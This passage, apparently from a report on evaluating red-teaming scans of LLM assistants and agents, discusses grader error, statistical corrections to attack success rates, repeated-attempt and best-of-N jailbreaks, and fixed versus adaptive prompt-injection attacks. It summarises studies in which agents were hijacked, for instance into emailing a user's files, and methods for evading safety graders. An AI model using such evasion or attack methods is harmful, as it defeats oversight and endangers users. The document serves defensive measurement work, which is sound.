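*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) reports how often four graders designed to recognise unsafe content missed harmful replies and wrongly flagged others. The test used 100 replies, half of them harmful. The best grader, WildGuard, missed 2% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful replies. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the replies as stories. Human annotators still gave them the same labels, but WildGuard's miss rate rose to 12%, and another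 grader, HarmBench, went from missing 12% to missing 36%. Each harmful reply accounts for two percentage points, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Some jailbreaks, such as asking the homework tutor to act out a scene, produce replies in this style. An attack could therefore get past the tutor's rules and also make the grader less likely to detect the harmful reply.

Eiras and colleagues also added harmless text around the harmful replies. WildGuard, the most accurate grader on ordinary replies, then missed all of them. A grader's good score on a standard test is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a target that an attacker can steer into writing unusual replies.

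*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results for four specialised graders, which the researchers checked against 6,642 human labels on replies from four models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the graders did only slightly better than chance. This shows that they were poor at telling real successes from convincing imitations, not that a normal scan's verdicts are close to random. The researchers labelled only replies that another automatic grader had already flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that make up most of a scan and are easy to grade.

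False alarms can also make an attack look stronger than it is. One of the five attacks tried up to 10,000 variations of each request, and each reply gave the grader another chance to make a mistake. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

Adding more graders did not solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* almost all agreed and were consistently wrong. In Erez and colleagues' study, a majority vote among three language models was right 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than Grok-4.1 alone. Graders trained on similar material may well make the same mistakes, so a second automatic grader is a poor substitute for a human one.

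The direction of a grader's errors is also hard to predict. Nguyen and colleagues graded eight attacks on three models in three ways. The average success rate was 68.3% with a list of refusal phrases, 20.0% with a trained classifier and 26.8% with the language model Qwen3. For the translation attack, the rates were 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%, so it ranked first under two graders and last under the third. The classifier was the strictest grader on average but was far more lenient than Qwen3 on this attack. For the story attack, the classifier's rate was 0% and Qwen3's was 37.3%. A company therefore cannot pick a strict grader and assume that its errors will be on the safe side.

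Automatic graders may also fail to apply a company's own rules. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 language models as graders, some general and some specialised in safety. The graders could learn from new information, but they rarely changed a verdict when the context or definition of safety they were given conflicted with the one they already had. If the insurer forbids refunds for theft without a police report, a general safety grader would normally find nothing dangerous in a polite message approving such a refund, and stating the rule in the grader's instructions may not be enough to change its verdict.

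For refunds, the insurer can avoid much of this trouble. Its dummy payment system records every refund, so a short program can compare each one with the policy. The team still needs to read the replies in case the assistant promises money without sending it, but the main result no longer depends on someone's judgment of the wording. Attacks meant to extract advice or offensive text leave no such record, and most of the insurer's other 500 prompts are probably of this kind.

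Some toolmakers now measure their graders. According to garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, the developers have tested some, but not all, of their graders, which they call detectors, on replies labelled by people and language models, and they publish the results. Where measurements exist, garak takes them into account in the confidence interval around an attack success rate. Otherwise, according to its documentation, "a perfect detector is assumed". Users may not realise that the interval could leave out grader error altogether.

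### Correcting the attack success rate

Medical screening has the same problem. A test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones, so the share who test positive differs from the share who are ill. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language-model graders, and it also works for text-matching graders.

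The correction needs two facts about the grader. Sensitivity is the share of truly successful attacks that it flags, so a grader that misses 37% of successes has a sensitivity of 0.63. Specificity is the share of truly failed attacks that it passes, so a grader that wrongly flags 1% of failures has a specificity of 0.99. The observed rate is the share of all attacks that it flags, and the true rate is the share that really worked. Flags come from both real successes and false alarms:

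observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The insurer's grader flagged 12 of 600 attacks as successful, or 2%. If it misses 37% of successes, as in Fujitsu's worst case, and never raises a false alarm, it catches 63% of them. The true success rate would then be 0.02 / 0.63, or about 3.2%. That is around 19 successful attacks, of which the grader caught 12.

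If the grader also flags 1% of failed attacks, the estimate becomes (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.63 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.62, or about 1.6%. That means around 10 attacks worked and the grader caught 6 of them. The other 6 flags are false alarms. A 1% false-alarm rate cuts the estimate in half because almost all of the 600 attacks failed, and 1% of those failures produces about as many flags as the real successes do.

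With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the estimate falls to zero, since 600 failed attacks would produce 12 false flags. With a higher false-alarm rate, the estimate becomes negative. A true rate can't be negative, so the team would report zero and check whether it had mismeasured the false-alarm rate or the result was due to chance. If the team has read the 12 flagged replies and found even one real success, it knows the true rate is above zero.

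The correction doesn't help much with the refund result either. The grader flagged none of the 100 refund prompts, and if it raises no false alarms, the formula gives zero no matter how many successes the grader misses. Yet a grader that misses 37% of successes would miss a single improper refund 37% of the time. If there were three, and its mistakes were independent, it would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Checking the payment records or carefully reading the 100 replies would be a far better way to find improper refunds than any formula.

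A team can use corrected rates to compare two systems only if it knows how the grader performs on each. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each give harmful replies to half of the attacks, and a grader that judges 80% of each system's replies correctly. The first system appears to fail 46% of the time and the second 60%. This would happen if the grader caught 76% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 16% of the safe ones from the first system, but caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% from the second. They also cite a study in which two graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe replies for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

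Correcting a grader's results with error rates measured on another system can make them less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) focuses on the denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags successes and failures equally often. When the denominator is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the numerator. In a test with biology questions, its value for one grader was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. On the same questions, a comparison that used a single set of error rates for both models ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. These graders were marking exam answers, but the arithmetic is the same for attacks.

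### Estimating the error rates by hand

The insurer can estimate both error rates by labelling some of its own replies. It should add a few borderline examples to its written definition of harm, and hide the grader's verdicts from the labellers to avoid influencing them. At least two people should label some of the same replies. If they often disagree, the definition is probably unclear, and no grader can be expected to follow it either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that outside labellers first had to pass a ten-question quiz, and that the researchers then reviewed 90 of their labels and agreed with 95% on whether the reply was harmful.

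Since the grader flagged only 12 replies, the team should read them all, mixed in with a random sample of the 588 that passed. Suppose it finds that 9 of the 12 flagged replies came from successful attacks and 3 were false alarms. Suppose it also finds 2 successful attacks that the grader missed among 200 sampled passes.

The team found 2 misses in the 200 passes it read, which scales to about 6 in all 588. The scan then had roughly 15 successes, of which the grader caught 9, for a sensitivity of 60%. Dividing 9 by only the 11 successes that people saw would give 82%, which is much too high because it leaves out the estimated misses in the unread passes. The other 585 attacks failed, and the grader wrongly flagged 3 of them, so its specificity is about 99.5%. The corrected attack success rate is 15 out of 600, or 2.5%.

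These estimates are rough. Finding one more miss among the 200 would add about three successes to the total and raise the rate to 3%. Reading the other 388 passes would give the team an exact count of the successes in the scan, apart from its own labelling mistakes, and make the correction unnecessary. At a minute each, this would take about six and a half hours, which may be the best use of a working day for a scan of this size.

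The correction is more useful for a company that scans every week or sends tens of thousands of prompts. Such a company can measure the grader once on a labelled set and reuse the result for as long as the system, the attacks and the grader stay much the same. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten true successes and ten true failures to get a rough estimate of the error rates, then using a formula to divide the remaining labelling.

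If 2.5% of attacks work, a person would have to read about 2,000 randomly sampled replies to find 50 true successes. To get more, the team can add successes from earlier scans or from a scan of the same assistant with its filters off. It should check that the added successes look like the ones it expects to see, because blatant examples will make the grader seem more sensitive than it is.

At low attack success rates, though, most of the labelling should go to failed attacks, because the estimate depends so much on the false-alarm rate. If the team labels 100 failures and finds one false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. If the grader also misses 37% of successes, the corrected success rate could be anywhere from zero to 3.2%. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels give a confidence interval just under ten percentage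 points wide. That may be good enough when the grader flags 30% of attacks, as it does in their example, but it helps little in deciding whether the true rate is 1% or 3%.

The labels should also cover each important kind of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a grader's accuracy separately for each target and attack method, and the large differences between garak's categories show why. An insurer that labels only replies to requests for offensive jokes will learn very little about how well the grader recognises an improper refund.

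## What a pass rate shows about rare and repeated attacks

Suppose the insurer's team has read all 600 replies, settled every doubt about the grading, and found that exactly 12 attacks worked. None of the 100 attacks that sought an improper refund succeeded. The board cares more about next year, when people may make thousands of attempts and repeat the ones that fail.

### No successes in 100 attacks

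A clean result can easily be luck. If every refund attack had a 1% chance of working, there would still be about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that all 100 failed. That falls to about 5% if each attack had a 3% chance of working, and to less than 1% if each had a 5% chance. The team can therefore nearly rule out a success rate of 5%, but 1% remains plausible.

Statisticians often draw the line at the success rate that would give a clean result only 5% of the time, and call it the 95% upper bound. If n attacks are independent and each has a probability p of working, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n. The bound is the value of p for which

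(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the insurer's 100 refund attacks, the bound is about 3%. If people try 2,000 times to get an improper refund next year, a 3% success rate would mean 60 payouts, and the clean scan does not rule that out. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 attacks without a success.

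According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require this rule when a suspected side effect never appeared in a drug's trials, and researchers can also apply it to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. A subgroup's bound depends only on its own tests. If ten of the refund prompts had been in Spanish and all ten had failed, the bound for Spanish would be 26%. (This uses the exact equation, because 3/n is too rough for fewer than about 30 tests.) *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects were seen" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Readers of red-teaming results should likewise ask how many successful attacks the grader missed. If it missed 37% of them, the insurer's bound would rise from 3% to nearly 5%.

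### Why 100 prompts may not be 100 tests

The rule of three assumes that each test is a separate random draw from the attacks the system will face, which is rarely true of red-team scans.

Many prompts are variants of the same template. If the 100 refund prompts reword just five stories, and the assistant reacts the same way to every version of a story, the team has in effect run five tests. The upper bound for five clean tests is 45%. Rewording sometimes does change the result, so the right figure is probably between 3% and 45%, but the pass rate doesn't show where. The team can get a rough idea from the attacks that worked. If most of the 12 successes came from two or three templates, variants of a template probably tend to succeed or fail together.

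Repairs cause a similar problem. Suppose three refund prompts had worked at first, and the team had adjusted the system prompt until all 100 failed. The score would be 0 out of 100, but the team would have chosen the fix because it produced that score. The team would need new prompts before it could use the rule again.

The harder problem is that an attack list contains only attacks its makers had read about or thought of, so it isn't a random sample of future attacks. A longer list of the same kind doesn't fix this. If the system passed 30,000 tests, all typed by a customer, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.01%, but the team still wouldn't know how it handles instructions hidden in a repair shop's invoice.

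For ordinary use, testers can get much closer to a random sample by replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did for its simulated coding work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that failure rates in such replays helped predict the rates after release, and did so better than tests on real conversations chosen for being adversarial. A random sample of last year's refund claims, including the fraudulent ones, would give the insurer a reasonable estimate for next year if people behaved the same way. But last year's fraudsters were presumably trying to fool a claims clerk, and people trying to fool a language model may use quite different methods.

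### A small chance, many times over

A scan that sends each prompt once estimates how often a single attempt works, but an attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
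| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |

The clean scan in the bottom row does not rule out a success rate just under 3%. At that rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one refund from the insurer.

A single-attempt pass rate is hard to interpret because real attacks don't all have the same chance of working. The insurer's 2% could mean that each of the 600 prompts works one time in 50, so about 87% of them would work at least once in 100 attempts. Or it could mean that 12 prompts always work and the other 588 never do, so the figure would stay at 2% however many attempts were made. Sending the 12 successful prompts again, perhaps ten times each, is a quick way to tell these cases apart. If they rarely work again, many of the prompts that failed may also have a small chance of working.

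Results from real models lie between these extremes. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes prompt injections against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five harmful tasks, such as emailing a user's files to a stranger, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attack had had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, the average would have reached almost 100% after 25. But about a fifth of the attacks failed every time, and a few more attempts at those would probably not have helped much.

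In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the best-known study of repeated attacks, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) put 159 harmful requests to several leading models up to 10,000 times each, with small random changes to the text every time. Those models are now long out of date. When asked once in plain wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of the 159 requests (0.6%), which a scan would have reported as a pass rate of 99.4%. With 100 altered versions of each request, the attack succeeded on 41% of the requests, and with 10,000 it succeeded on 78%. The researchers checked all the flagged replies by hand to exclude false alarms.

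With 500 randomly altered attempts per request, the attack broke GPT-4o on 56% of requests, 22 times the rate for sending the plain wording 500 times. Resending the plain wording achieved very little at the setting that makes a model's replies vary least. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues more generally that a figure for repeated attempts is meaningful only if the attempts are "genuinely different". If neither the prompt nor the target varies, later attempts only repeat the first.

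Repeating a request can be enough to get a harmful reply from some models. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, researchers repeatedly sent requests without changing them, and half of the requests eventually got a reply that a language-model grader marked as harmful. In an informal check by hand, the figure was 42%. The researchers are not sure why repetition worked. The model may have a small chance of complying each time, or it may sometimes produce muddled text that the grader marks as harmful. They recommend reporting failure rates for several numbers of attempts, which a suite can do easily if it records each attempt.

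The number of attempts the insurer should test depends on how many its website allows. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can try 10,000 times without anybody noticing, but a policyholder who files the same claim 100 times ought to attract attention. If the insurer locked refunds on a policy after five rejected requests, an attack with a 1% chance per attempt would succeed about 5% of the time, instead of 63% with 100 attempts. The lock would be less effective against a repair shop, because it sends in invoices for many customers.

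### Forecasting failures that a scan is too small to find

Sending every prompt 10,000 times is expensive, so researchers have tried to predict the attack success rate from fewer attempts. Hughes and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 1,000 attempts and extended it to 10,000. For text attacks, the forecasts were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They tended to be too low for the models that were easiest to break.

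A simpler method is to estimate each request's success rate from, say, 100 attempts and put it into the formula for repeated attempts. This fails for requests that never worked in those attempts, because their estimated rate is zero and the formula then gives a zero chance of success for any number of attempts. But by the rule of three, such a request could have a success rate of up to 3%, which would make a success almost certain within 1,000 attempts.

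*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating how success rates are spread across all the requests together. In effect, this gives some of the requests with no successes a small chance of success instead of zero. Predictions of the result of 1,000 attempts from 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, 93% of requests succeeded, while the simple method predicted 77% and the new one 89%.

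In their model, the share of requests that have never worked shrinks by about the same factor with each tenfold increase in attempts. For example, if 40% have never worked after 100 attempts and the factor is 0.4, then 16% will have never worked after 1,000 and about 6% after 10,000. The factor differs between attacks, so their ranking can change with the number of attempts. The attack that made random changes to the text had a lower success rate than another attack after one attempt, but a higher one by the fifteenth. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success rates follow such a regular pattern, which is a good reason not to extend the curve far beyond the tested range.

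A company may also face many different requests rather than one request repeated. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), researchers mostly from Anthropic used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict how likely the most effective of up to 90,000 questions was to get a harmful answer. They had a model write 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, they measured the probability that the target would give a particular harmful answer, even when it was far too small to show up in an ordinary test. They then fitted a straight line, on a suitable scale, to the ten highest probabilities in the small test and extended it to larger numbers of questions. They used only the top ten because most of the risk comes from a few unusually effective questions.

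The forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When the researchers used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution. But the average error was about fiftyfold, so the forecasts that missed must have been far off. Many of the probabilities were tiny, and an error of that size may not matter much for them in practice.

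The insurer would find this method hard to use. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the model. A company that rents its model may be unable to do this. It could estimate the probabilities by sampling, but even 100 replies to each of 100 prompts would take 10,000 conversations. The researchers also assume that future questions come from the same source as the test questions, and that attackers don't adjust their questions in response to the model's replies.

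### Flaws that turn up only once

Software testers use a different method to estimate what they have missed, which is to count the findings that turned up exactly once. If a tester keeps finding the same few bugs, more testing of the same kind will probably not find many others. If most of the bugs have appeared only once, it will probably find more. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't caught before.

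Suppose the insurer's 12 successful attacks exposed six flaws. One flaw turned up five times, another three times and the other four once each. Now imagine shuffling all 600 tests and looking at the last one. It reveals a flaw that none of the other 599 had found only if it is one of the four tests whose flaw appeared once, and the chance of that is 4/600, or about 0.7%. This is the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next attack from the same source will expose a new flaw:

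chance of a new flaw ≈ flaws seen exactly once / number of tests

The pass rate does not show this. Even if the team repairs all six flaws perfectly, it should still expect about 0.7% of new attacks from the suite to succeed. If the 12 successes had instead come from two flaws found six times each, the estimate would be zero, and the team could be more confident in its repairs.

The estimate depends on what counts as the same flaw. If the four single findings all worked because the assistant accepts any user's claim to be an employee, they are one flaw found four times, and the estimate drops to zero. Counting all 12 successes as separate flaws raises it to 2%. The most useful test of whether two attacks exploit the same flaw is probably whether one repair would stop both.

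The estimate also needs a safety margin. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend it to developers as a cautious upper bound, and on average it is slightly too high. But in their simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, it was below the true value 43% of the time.

The method can't be used on the refund attacks as it stands, because a scan with no findings has none that occurred exactly once. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) addresses this problem in fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs to make it crash. Crashes are rare, so Böhme counted the different paths that inputs took through the program's code, and treated a crash as a new finding even on a familiar path. After 12 hours of fuzzing a widely used image library, 447 paths had occurred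 exactly once in 63.6 million inputs, so the chance that the next input would do something new was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, 95 paths had occurred exactly once in 124.8 million inputs, and the chance was about 8 in ten million. The fuzzer had found no crashes, but Böhme could still estimate the remaining risk because a crash would have counted as something new.

The insurer could copy this by recording which tools the assistant uses in each test, in what order, and whether money leaves the account. If the hundredth refund attack still produces a new sequence, the team has not tested enough.

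AI agents can fail in so many ways that this takes a lot of testing. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, applied a related method to about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which they identified 538 types of failure. The method puts an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a new type of failure. The bound stays valid even if a developer checks it after every session and stops testing once it is low enough. An ordinary 95% bound would be unreliable if used this way, because the developer would sometimes stop on a lucky streak. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new type was below 10%. The method also treats all failures alike, so the types still undiscovered could easily include a rare but disastrous one.

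### When the attacker learns

All these estimates describe attacks from the same source as the tests. Böhme notes that his apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that, for security, the estimate holds for an attacker who has similar or fewer resources and whose tool is no more efficient than the tester's.

A forecast can be wrong even when the tool stays the same, because the tool may learn as it runs. The fuzzer in Böhme's experiments uses what it discovers to choose later inputs. Most of his estimates were still good, but ten minutes into one run, when the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the program's code, the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The fuzzer reached 83.3%, and Böhme attributes the jump to the way it adapts.

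The four flaws that turned up only once may mislead the insurer most. Each had roughly a 1-in-600 chance of appearing in any one of the suite's tests, but a person who discovers one can use it on every later attempt.

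## How fixed attack sets compare with attackers who adapt

A suite with a fixed list of prompts sends the next one regardless of how the assistant answered the last. Someone trying to cheat the insurer would use each answer to choose the next request. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the policy doesn't cover, and the assistant declines but mentions that refunds under $50 need no receipt. The customer might then ask for $49. After a few weeks, the customer could be using attacks that are on no existing list, each chosen because the assistant had handled something similar badly.

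The main objection to suites is that resisting known attacks is weak evidence that a system will resist an attacker who adapts. Since early 2025, several research groups have tested this objection by running existing attacks on a system and then attacks developed for that system.

### An agent that resisted the old attacks

In January 2025, CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute, tried prompt injections on an agent built on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a public test environment from ETH Zurich in which an agent does routine tasks with simulated tools. The upgraded model resisted existing attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them worked 11% of the time.

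CAISI then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks specifically for this model, and the strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The testers developed the attacks on a random subset of the tasks in one environment, an office workspace, and measured them on tasks they had set aside, so the success rate did not simply come from fitting the attacks to the test. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the application.

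The 81% is for the best new attack, and the others presumably succeeded less often. Still, a company that ran only the existing attacks would have reported a pass rate of at least 89% for an agent that a better attack could hijack about four times out of five.

### Twelve defenses, tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defenses, including instructions that remind a model which text to trust, filters, and extra training on known attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat each defense, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defenses.

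One of their methods was an automated search in which a language model proposed attacks, a second model scored how close each one came to working, and the first model used the more promising attempts to write the next batch. The search could try up to 800 attacks in each scenario but rarely needed that many. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 tries, depending on the model and the defense.

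The results for GPT-5 Mini show how little a fixed attack can reveal. The researchers tested the model with no added defense and with each of seven defenses. AgentDojo's standard attack, a single template, had a success rate of 0% in all eight set-ups, while the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios. A company using the template to choose a defense would have had no reason to prefer one set-up over another, or to suspect that all eight were weak.

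These figures exaggerate the benefit of adapting, because the search had up to 800 tries in each scenario and the template was a single attack. The search also had help that a real attacker might lack, such as each filter's confidence score. The number of tries distorts CAISI's comparison less, since AgentDojo normally gives each attack one try.

### What public contests found

Gray Swan, a security company, runs contests in which members of the public attack AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest held in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and contestants got every model to commit every type of violation in the contest. Instructions hidden in outside material worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for messages typed directly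 to the agent. An insurer that tests only typed messages may therefore miss the more dangerous route.

Gray Swan then made a fixed test set from 4,700 of the attacks and ran it on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single try produced 20% to 60% of the violations, depending on the model. With 10 to 100 tries, most models committed nearly all of them. A fixed set can therefore be a demanding test, at least while its attacks are new and come from skilled people.

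Gray Swan held another contest in late 2025, with newer models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, contestants had to hijack the agent and keep its final reply from revealing the attack. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants did not seem to be running out of attacks.

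The 0.5% is an average over all attempts, including beginners'. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for the same model on a different Gray Swan test of very strong attacks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time when given one try and 63% of the time when given 100 tries.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. But none of the attacks developed against Qwen3 VL, one of the easiest models to hijack, worked on Opus 4.5. This is a serious problem for fixed suites whose attacks were developed against older or weaker models. A strong model will probably resist nearly all of them, even if a skilled person could break it.

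Keeping successful attacks secret makes the problem worse. Gray Swan shared the full set of attacks with the UK and US government institutes, and gave each developer the attacks on its own models. It sensibly limited the public release to 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models, which outsiders cannot download. But if a suite added those attacks, a company using one of the closed models could expect a perfect score, because Gray Swan had chosen attacks that failed on that model.

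CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends contests particularly for models that already resist known fixed attacks. Gray Swan has continued to run them, with rounds in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October, Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet, with $300,000 in prizes.

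Contests have limits too. If a future contest produces few successful attacks, it may be hard to tell how much this reflects robust models and how much it reflects a shortage of skilled attackers. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, interviewed the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson. In the first contest, in 2024, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. The top contestant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have become much more robust since then, but Fredrikson said that fewer people are now able and willing to attack them, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

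### How far the gap has narrowed

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports fixed and adaptive tests of the same models. The fixed test uses attacks from one of Gray Swan's contests. For coding agents, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, with 200 tries in each of 40 scenarios. For agents that browse the web, it used attacks by professional red-teamers, with 10 tries in each of 129 scenarios. All figures in the table are for models using extended thinking, and those in the last two columns are for models without additional safeguards.

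| Claude model | Fixed attacks: success within 15 tries | Shade: coding scenarios broken | Professional red-teamers: browser scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 (58%) | 81 of 129 (63%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 (18%) | 9 of 129 (7%) |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 (20%) | 71 of 129 (55%) |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 (33%) | 11 of 129 (9%) |

All four models do well on the fixed test, and Mythos 5 does better than Sonnet 5. In the browser, however, the red-teamers' attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in more than half of the scenarios and against Sonnet 5 in only 7%, with fewer tries than the fixed test allowed. The scenarios were different, so adaptation can't explain the whole difference. But a buyer choosing between the two for a browsing agent by the fixed test would have picked Mythos 5, the more vulnerable one in the browser.

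The Shade figures could be too low, because Anthropic developed the coding attacks on earlier models and reused them, so the attacker never adapted to Opus 5 itself. They could also be too high, because the attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios, and a real attacker would rarely know the target so well or get 200 tries unnoticed.

Even so, the progress is large. The red-teamers' attacks broke Opus 4.8 in 63% of the browser scenarios and Opus 5 in 9%, or in none with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. In February, according to VentureBeat, 200 tries were enough to hijack Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases when it operated a computer through its screen, a figure consistent with 11 of 14 scenarios. Opus 5 failed in one of the 14 scenarios in Anthropic's July test of computer use.

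In CAISI's test, the gap between old and new attacks was 70 percentage points. For Opus 5, the gap between the fixed test and the adaptive ones is about 30 points in coding and 7 in browsing. The tests are too different for a close comparison, but the gap seems to have narrowed for the best models, mainly because adaptive attacks now work less often.

The trend is uneven. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) comes closest to comparing the fixed and adaptive parts of a single ready-made tool. It tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests using HackAgent, an open-source toolkit from an Italian research institute. The fixed part disguised each request in six standard ways. The adaptive part, tree search, had an attacker model write several versions of a prompt, drop those that did badly and develop the rest. An apparent success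 counted only if at least four of five language-model judges found the reply harmful.

The fixed disguises worked in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, while tree search worked on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests. This comparison slightly understates how well the disguises worked, because each one counted as a separate attempt and a whole tree search counted as one. The disguises succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5, so they worked on at most 1.0% and 0.2% of requests, even if every success was on a different request. Tree search succeeded on at least eight times as many requests for Opus 4.8 and 23 times as many for Fable 5.

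Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worse than Fable 5. Tree search succeeded on 8.8% of the requests. A simpler method, which rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive without using the model's reply, succeeded on 7.6%, compared with 0.4% for Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase. For Fable 5.1, rewording the requests seems to have mattered much more than responding to refusals.

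### Automated attackers against people

The suites' supporters have a good reply to the objection that automated attacks don't adapt as human attackers do. Automated methods such as tree search can now adapt their attacks without a human expert, and they can run without breaks.

The most cited evidence comes from Dreadnode, which sells automated red teaming and so has an interest in the answer. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 puzzles on the company's training site, such as getting a protected model to reveal a secret. It counted each person's work on each puzzle as one case. People who used some automation solved the puzzle in 69.5% of cases, and people who worked only by hand solved it in 47.6%.

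But this mostly compares people who used scripts with people who didn't. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the same person also attacked by hand. Everyone chose whether to automate, so those who did may have been more skilled or determined. The researchers add that they probably misclassified some manual sessions as automated, and that people are more likely to write a script for a hard puzzle.

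Automated and manual attacks differed most clearly in persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged 8. One script failed 613 times before it got a chatbot to reveal a protected part of a database. When manual attackers succeeded, they were usually faster.

Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with human contestants on the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. However, this compares one run of a program with the combined attempts of many people, in some cases several hundred. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did. On this evidence, an automated attacker from 2025 was about as good as a strong individual, but not as good as a large group.

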